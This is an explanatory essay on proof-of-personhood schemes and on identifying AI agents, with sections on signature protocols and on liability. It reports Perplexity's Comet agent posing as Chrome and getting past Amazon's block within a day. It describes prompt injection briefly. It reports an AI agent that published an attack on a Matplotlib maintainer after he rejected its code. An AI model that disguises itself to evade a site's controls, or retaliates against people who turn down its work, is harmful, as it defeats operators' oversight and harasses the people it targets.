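World ID for Zoom became generally available to Zoom's business customers on 18 October 2026. It compares the Orb's picture of a participant with a live selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, everyone in the meeting sees a "Human" badge on the participant's video. World promotes it with the case of Arup, an engineering company that lost $25.6 million in 2024 after an employee joined a call on which every other participant was a deepfake.

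The badge does not give the participant's name, so colleagues still have to recognise the face. An impostor who wore a copy of the finance director's face should fail the match, because the Orb photographed a different face. However, one check keeps the badge active on the Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days. Late in that period, the badge is weak evidence about the person on screen, because someone else may have taken over the account. A company worried about fraud would do better to require a new check before each large payment.

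Zoom also has little use for proof that participants are unique, which is World's main advantage over ordinary face recognition. Proof of uniqueness is more useful for concert tickets. World's Concert Kit lets artists reserve tickets for verified people, and a limit of one or two per person would be hard to enforce with email addresses. World's other partners include the dating app Tinder and the electronic signature service DocuSign.

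On the same day as the Zoom release, World announced products for banks and other financial companies. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that the products combine checks that a live person is present with cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents. Torpey notes that World named no bank as a customer. Two of the first financial companies to try the Zoom product, Bain Capital and Pantera Capital, had also bought WLD, directly or through a crypto arm, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand.

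World offers to place Orbs in employers' offices. Employees then don't have to travel to one, but this raises another doubt about consent, because an employee may find it harder to refuse an employer than to turn down a token.

### Personhood credentials from several issuers

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a general standard for proof of personhood that governments, companies or other organisations could meet, with or without iris scans. An issuer would give each person at most one credential. The holder could use a different pseudonym with each service, and neither the issuer nor the services could trace or link the holder's activity, even if they worked together.

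Adler and colleagues based the proposal on the assumptions that AI systems could not pass for a person face to face and could not break modern cryptography. An issuer would therefore require an in-person meeting or a document that someone had obtained in person. The second assumption depends on the algorithms an issuer uses, so the issuer has to be able to replace them.

The proposal recommends having several issuers, so that no single one can exclude people or control the system. This loosens the limit on accounts. If a site accepts ten issuers and one person qualifies with all of them, that person can open ten accounts. This is still far better than no limit and may be good enough for a forum, but a close vote needs a stricter rule. To enforce one account per person across all ten, the issuers would have to compare their records, which would bring back the central register the proposal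 is meant to avoid.

Government documents are the most obvious basis for such credentials, because states have already checked who their citizens are. Modern passports contain a chip with data that the issuing state has digitally signed. The Block (2026) reports that World's ProveKit software can prove in zero knowledge that such a signature is genuine, so a website doesn't need to see the document. World had earlier begun offering passport-based credentials, which Biometric Update describes as proof of age, nationality and "unique passport ownership".

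A passport check can count the same person more than once, because a citizen of two countries can have two passports and a renewed passport has a new number. It also excludes people without documents, roughly 800 million by the World Bank's count. A state can issue false identities to its own agents or refuse documents to its critics. But where nearly everyone has an identity card, a government scheme can reach far more people than World has, without a new scan.

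### Asking other people

Social-graph schemes use relationships between accounts to judge whether each account belongs to a different person. An attacker can create a million accounts and connect them to one another, but each connection to a real person requires that person's trust. The fake accounts therefore form a large cluster with few links to real people. SybilGuard, a method from 2006, follows random paths through the network and accepts accounts whose paths cross. Paths from fake accounts rarely leave their cluster, so the number of fakes it accepts depends on how many real people the attacker has fooled.

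Vouching needs no biometrics or documents, but it works only if people are careful about whom they vouch for. Many people accept requests from strangers online, and an AI agent can now keep up thousands of friendly conversations at once. Someone with two separate circles of friends could also get a second identity by having each circle vouch for a different one. People with few contacts in the network, including most newcomers, may find nobody to vouch for them. The graph is also sensitive because it shows who knows whom.

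In his essay, Buterin compared these approaches and found none ideal. Special hardware such as the Orb can keep users' data fairly private and is hard to fool, but it concentrates power in its makers. Checks that use an ordinary phone camera reach more people but are easier to fake. Social graphs spread power more widely, but they are hard to start and reveal more about people's relationships.

| Approach | What limits people to one credential | Who could create fake people | Who is most likely to be left out |
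|---|---|---|---|
| Special biometric hardware | Comparison with everyone enrolled | The maker of the device, or someone who hacks it | People far from a device or unwilling to use it |
| Government ID | State registers | The state or a corrupt official | People without documents |
| Social graph | The number of links to real people | Members who vouch dishonestly | People with few contacts in the network |

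Buterin suggested starting with biometrics and moving towards social graphs in the long run. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) instead combines two kinds of credential. A trusted authority issues personhood credentials, which establish that each holder is unique. People then issue one another relationship credentials, which record real-world dealings and reputation. A user can prove facts about both in zero knowledge, for example that a certain number of verified people vouch for them, without revealing who those people are.

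The two kinds of credential cover each other's weaknesses. A thousand fake accounts can't build a reputation by praising one another if every reviewer needs a personhood credential, and someone who buys a personhood credential doesn't get the relationships they would need. Choudhuri and colleagues define what a perfectly trustworthy intermediary would do and give constructions that achieve the same result without one. The guarantee applies only after the authority has issued the credentials, so the constructions cannot detect an authority that gives one person two personhood credentials, or a holder who lends both kinds to someone else.

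## Identifying AI agents and the people who answer for them

Proof of personhood can limit someone to one account, but it doesn't stop them from letting an AI agent use it. A website then has to decide whether the agent is its customer's representative or an intruder. US courts have been considering this question since November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its web browser, Comet. Comet's agent, the Assistant, can use a person's Amazon account to compare and buy products.

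### Amazon v. Perplexity

In a letter from its lawyer, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon demanded that Perplexity make Comet identify itself as an AI agent, and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decision about whether to admit it. Kaba wrote that Comet had been presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon noticed this in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify the agent. When Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked Comet, but a new version got past the block within 24 hours.

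Kaba argued that an agent might miss the best price or fail to add an item to an existing delivery. Comet might also endanger customers' data through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user differs from a crawler or a bot, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*. Perplexity accused Amazon of denying people the "right to hire labor", according to Customer Experience Dive. Perplexity also said Amazon was trying to protect its advertising from a competing product.

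Perplexity's comparison of Comet with hired labour supports less than the company wants. A shop can ask a customer's assistant who they work for, and can often refuse to deal with them. An employer is also normally responsible for what an employee does at work, so the comparison would make Comet's users responsible for its mistakes. Amazon instead compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a delivery app is a separate business that deals with the restaurant, whereas Comet runs on the customer's computer and uses the customer's account.

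On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the judge found "strong evidence" of a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 ruling against a company that kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. On this view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

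The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order about a week later and overturned it on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the decision depended on the route Comet's messages take. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's help.

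*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent.

The ruling covers only the federal hacking law and its Californian counterpart. Cooley notes that an AI company might still be liable under those laws if its own servers communicated with the website, or if it had more control over its agent. The court also left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service.

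Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on how Comet works, so new evidence about that could matter a great deal.

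Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the previous evening. Meta may have a weaker defence than Perplexity under the hacking laws, because Muse's browser runs in the cloud instead of on the user's computer.

### What a perfect test for humans would get wrong

A test for humans can't settle this dispute, since both companies agree that the Assistant is a machine. Suppose an online shop receives 10,000 visits to its checkout page. Honest customers make 9,000 of them, and their agents make 600. Bots trying stolen cards make 300, and people using stolen cards by hand make 100. A test that always told people from machines would block 900 visits, two thirds of them from customers' agents, and admit all 100 human fraudsters.

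It would help the shop more to know who sent the agent, what that person allowed it to do, and who will pay if it causes harm. Several systems are now designed to provide some of this information, mostly through digital signatures.

### How an agent signs a request

Browsers and bots usually identify themselves with a line of text that anyone can copy. This is how attackers with stolen passwords could pose as a popular AI agent at an online marketplace. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, replaces the name with a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the technical details. Suppose a travel company's agent wants to open a page on a hotel's website:

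1. The travel company creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
2. The agent's software prepares the request. It adds the location of the directory, an identifier for the key, the time and an expiry time.
3. The software signs these details, together with the name of the hotel's website, using the private key.
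4. The hotel's server looks up the directory, finds the public key with that identifier and uses it to check the signature.
5. If the signature is valid and has not expired, the hotel decides whether to admit the travel company's agents.

A common signature method, Ed25519, shows why the hotel can check the signature without being able to forge one. The private key yields a secret number a, and the public key is A = aB, where B is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. To sign a message M, the software derives a second secret number r and calculates

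R = rB and S = r + H(R, A, M) × a

where H is a public function that turns its inputs into a number. The signature consists of R and S. The hotel checks that

SB = R + H(R, A, M) × A

The two sides are equal because A is aB. If someone changes M, H gives a different number and the check fails. A forger would need a to produce a valid S for a new message, and the method relies on nobody being able to work out a from A.

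The signature shows only that someone with the travel company's key sent a request to the hotel's website during a certain period. TinyFish's *Web Bot Auth signs the sender* notes that a minimal signature doesn't cover which page the agent requested or what data it submitted, though the sender can choose to sign more. The signature also contains no information about the customer. According to TinyFish, the working group's charter excludes authenticating an agent's user and defining a vocabulary for the agent's intentions.

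OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests this way, but the standard is behind schedule. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, approved the working group in October 2025. The group planned to submit its main specifications by April 2026, according to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, but Meunier and Major's document was still a draft in August.

### Permission to spend money

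A shop takes a greater risk when an agent pays than when it reads a page. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops recognise agents that Visa has approved. It builds on the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, but the signature also covers the page the agent is visiting and a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent also includes a value that it uses only once, which helps the shop reject a copied request.

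The agent can also send signed information that helps the shop recognise the customer, such as a disguised form of an email address the shop already has on file. It can add payment details at checkout. The shop then has evidence that an approved agent sent the request and that the customer and card details came with it.

Valid signatures don't show that the customer wanted the purchase. If someone asks for a cheap flight to Boston and the agent books one to Austin, every signature can still be valid. Visa's approval of an agent is also not a promise to pay for the agent's mistakes.

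Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the customer's permission more precisely. The customer signs a "mandate", such as an instruction to buy black running shoes for at most $120 by Friday. If the agent spends $300, the mandate is evidence that the agent exceeded its instructions. But an uncomfortable pair for $110 would satisfy the mandate, and the customer would have to rely on the shop's returns policy. A mandate also can't show that the customer understood what they were signing.

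### Lending a proof of personhood to an agent

A signature can identify a travel company without showing whether its 10,000 requests come from 10,000 customers or from one. World released AgentKit in March 2026 to let sites count the people behind agents. A World ID holder registers an agent's digital wallet, which contains a private key. When the agent visits a participating site, it signs a challenge with this key. The site looks up the wallet and receives an anonymous identifier for the person who registered it.

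All of a person's agents share that identifier, so the site can apply one limit to all of them. If a restaurant allows two reservations per person, someone with 50 agents still gets only two. AgentKit also works with x402, a system that lets software pay small amounts for web requests. For example, a site could give each person three free searches and charge their agents for any more.

AgentKit shows that a World ID holder registered the wallet, but not that the holder approved a particular booking or even knows about it. The holder may have rented the credential to someone else. The restaurant also doesn't learn whom to contact if the agent causes trouble. An agent that uses the same wallet on two sites gives both the same address, so the sites can link its visits even if neither learns the owner's name.

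| System | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Someone with a company's key sent the request | Who the user is and what they allowed |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | A Visa-approved agent sent the request to browse or pay | Whether the customer wanted this purchase |
| Agent Payments Protocol | The customer signed certain instructions | Whether the agent followed them sensibly |
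| AgentKit | A World ID holder registered the agent's wallet | Who that person is and whether they still control the agent |

### IDs for individual agents

A company's key doesn't distinguish a malfunctioning agent from the company's other agents. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. They compared this with aircraft, where investigators need to identify a particular Boeing 747 as well as know the faults common to all 747s.

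An instance's ID could link to information about its developer, its safety certificates and past incidents involving the same system. A bank could check the certificates before letting the agent make a payment. If the agent malfunctioned, the ID could help the bank find someone able to shut it down. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most justified where AI systems could have a large impact, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people.

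Chan and another group of colleagues extended the idea in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). They argued that training an agent to behave well is not enough, because it will also deal with strangers and other companies' agents. Shared systems outside the agent would therefore need to connect its actions to a responsible person or company, govern how it deals with others, and help people detect and repair harm. One such system could reverse an agent's actions, known as a rollback, but this has limits because a bank can only sometimes reverse a mistaken transfer, and nobody can reliably recall a private document that an agent has published.

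These were research proposals. An ID is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it, and a certificate may be out of date, because an operator can give an agent new instructions or tools in minutes.

### Agents that don't register and keys that thieves steal

Fraudsters have no reason to register their agents and can make them look like ordinary browsers. A site can't refuse all unsigned requests, because browsers that people operate by hand don't normally sign theirs. Fraudsters' agents can therefore hide among human visitors, as the unidentified agents on the telecom carrier's sites did.

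Registration can still reduce the number of customers a site turns away. Suppose 540 of the 600 customers' agents in the earlier example sign their requests and the shop admits them. The shop would then block 360 visits, and 60 of them, or 17% instead of two thirds, would be from customers' agents. This assumes that the test for humans still makes no mistakes and that no fraudster uses a registered agent.

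Amazon's policy shows a problem with this answer. If a site uses identification mainly to block agents, a company that identifies its agent loses business to a company whose agent poses as an ordinary Chrome browser. A site that wants agents to register has to give some of them better access in return. Cloudflare and Visa both present signatures partly as a way for welcome agents to avoid being blocked.

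Someone who steals a private key can sign requests that look genuine until the key's owner withdraws it. Short expiry times on signatures don't help, because the thief can keep making new ones. The owner can remove the public key from the directory, but sites may keep using a saved copy for a while. Using separate keys for separate groups of agents limits the damage, since a company with one key for all its agents would have to stop them all.

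Prompt injection can cause similar harm without a theft. If a malicious page causes a genuine agent to send money to a criminal, the agent's own software signs the request. Spending limits and a final confirmation from the user offer more protection than a stronger signature, but each confirmation makes the agent less convenient to use.

### Gatekeepers and anonymity

*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined, argued that Amazon's reading of the hacking law would give companies "veto power" over how people use public information on their websites. A shop could then block tools that compare its prices with a rival's. Identifying agents makes such blocking easier, because the shop no longer has to guess which visitors use the tool.

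Web Bot Auth needs no central register, since anyone with a website can publish a key. An early IETF draft charter warned against creating new "choke points" around the identity of non-browser software. But a valid signature from an unknown company gives a hotel little reason to trust that company, and a small hotel won't investigate thousands of companies. It will probably use a list of approved agents from Cloudflare, Visa or another large firm, so a new agent may need such a firm's approval to reach most of the web.

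Another draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which an agent's operator can state its identity, its purpose and how often it expects to send requests. This would give small operators a standard way to introduce themselves, though the hotel would still have to decide whether to believe them.

Linking agents to people also creates a record of what those people do. An agent may search for a divorce lawyer, buy medicine and contact a journalist for someone. If it used the same named credential each time, the websites could combine their records, and a government could demand them. People have been able to browse without giving their names for decades, and using an agent is a poor reason to take away that option.

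*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for sites to admit wanted bots and limit how many requests they make without linking a request to a particular sender. This would be enough for many tasks, such as reading public pages. It is less suitable for a large purchase or a post that could damage someone's reputation, because anyone harmed may need to know who is responsible.

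A compromise is to let a trusted organisation keep the name of the person responsible for an agent and reveal it only under a court order. The website would see a pseudonym, and a victim could still find out who was responsible. But thieves could steal the organisation's records, and a government could misuse them, so people who fear their own government would have good reason not to rely on this protection.

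### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

An AI agent can't own money or appear as a defendant, so a person or company has to be liable for the harm it causes. No law in the United States assigns that liability for all agents, and who is liable depends on the kind of harm.

Users can often be bound by purchases that their AI agents make. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly prevents a court from rejecting a contract only because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If an agent has permission to buy groceries but orders a television, a court still has to decide whether the order is attributable to the user.

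Credit card rules are similarly uncertain. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Someone who deliberately gave an agent the card may have trouble proving that a later purchase was unauthorised.

The *Amazon v. Perplexity* ruling may also shift risk to users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's customers. The court treated those customers as the people who accessed the site, and they had agreed to Amazon's terms. Suing them would be commercially awkward for Amazon because they are its customers too, and it can close their accounts instead.

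A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led to trades at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed them. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that it had no right to do so. Because the trading software followed fixed rules, the judges considered whether its programmer had known of any mistake, and found that the programmer had not. This reasoning is harder to apply to an AI agent, since its developer may be unable to predict what it will do.

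A company that deploys AI to deal with the public can be liable for what the system tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply just as well to an agent that makes a booking.

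**The developer.** In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that screening software Workday supplied to many employers had discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that they had delegated a task to it. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated, but the ruling shows that a supplier can't always pass responsibility to its customers by calling its product a tool.

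Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They aren't automatically liable, because the injured person still has to prove their case.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone whose agent bought the wrong airline ticket.

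**The platform.** In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a forum from liability for what its users post, probably including posts they write with an agent. The law doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helped to create, so an AI company whose agent wrote a defamatory post would have a weaker claim to protection than the forum that hosted it. Online shops often bear the loss when someone uses a stolen card, because card networks commonly charge the shop for a disputed payment unless it used an additional identity check.

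### When nobody can trace the agent

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the submission. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors. Shambaugh could not tell who ran the agent. Someone who claimed to be its operator later contacted him but remained anonymous.

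A victim who doesn't know who runs an agent can sometimes sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a hosting company, payment firm or AI company to reveal records. These records can identify the operator if they paid with a card in their own name. The search may fail if the operator used stolen accounts, or if they ran an open-weight model on their own computer, since no AI company would have a log of the agent's actions. Even a successful search can cost the victim more than the harm did, especially if the operator lives in another country.

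If nobody finds the operator, the victim usually bears the loss, unless a rule shifts it to someone else, such as the shop that accepted a stolen card. Making the AI company pay for every untraceable agent would help some victims, but the company may have been unable to prevent the harm. This requirement would also push companies to collect more information about their users, including those who have done nothing wrong.

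A site can instead ask an anonymous agent for a deposit, which it keeps if the agent breaks the rules. If misuse would earn the operator G and the site detects it with probability p, the deposit must exceed G ÷ p to make misuse unprofitable on average. For a gain of $100 and a 20% chance of detection, the deposit must exceed $500. The site then wouldn't need the operator's name, but many honest customers couldn't spare the money, and others might lose their deposits by mistake.
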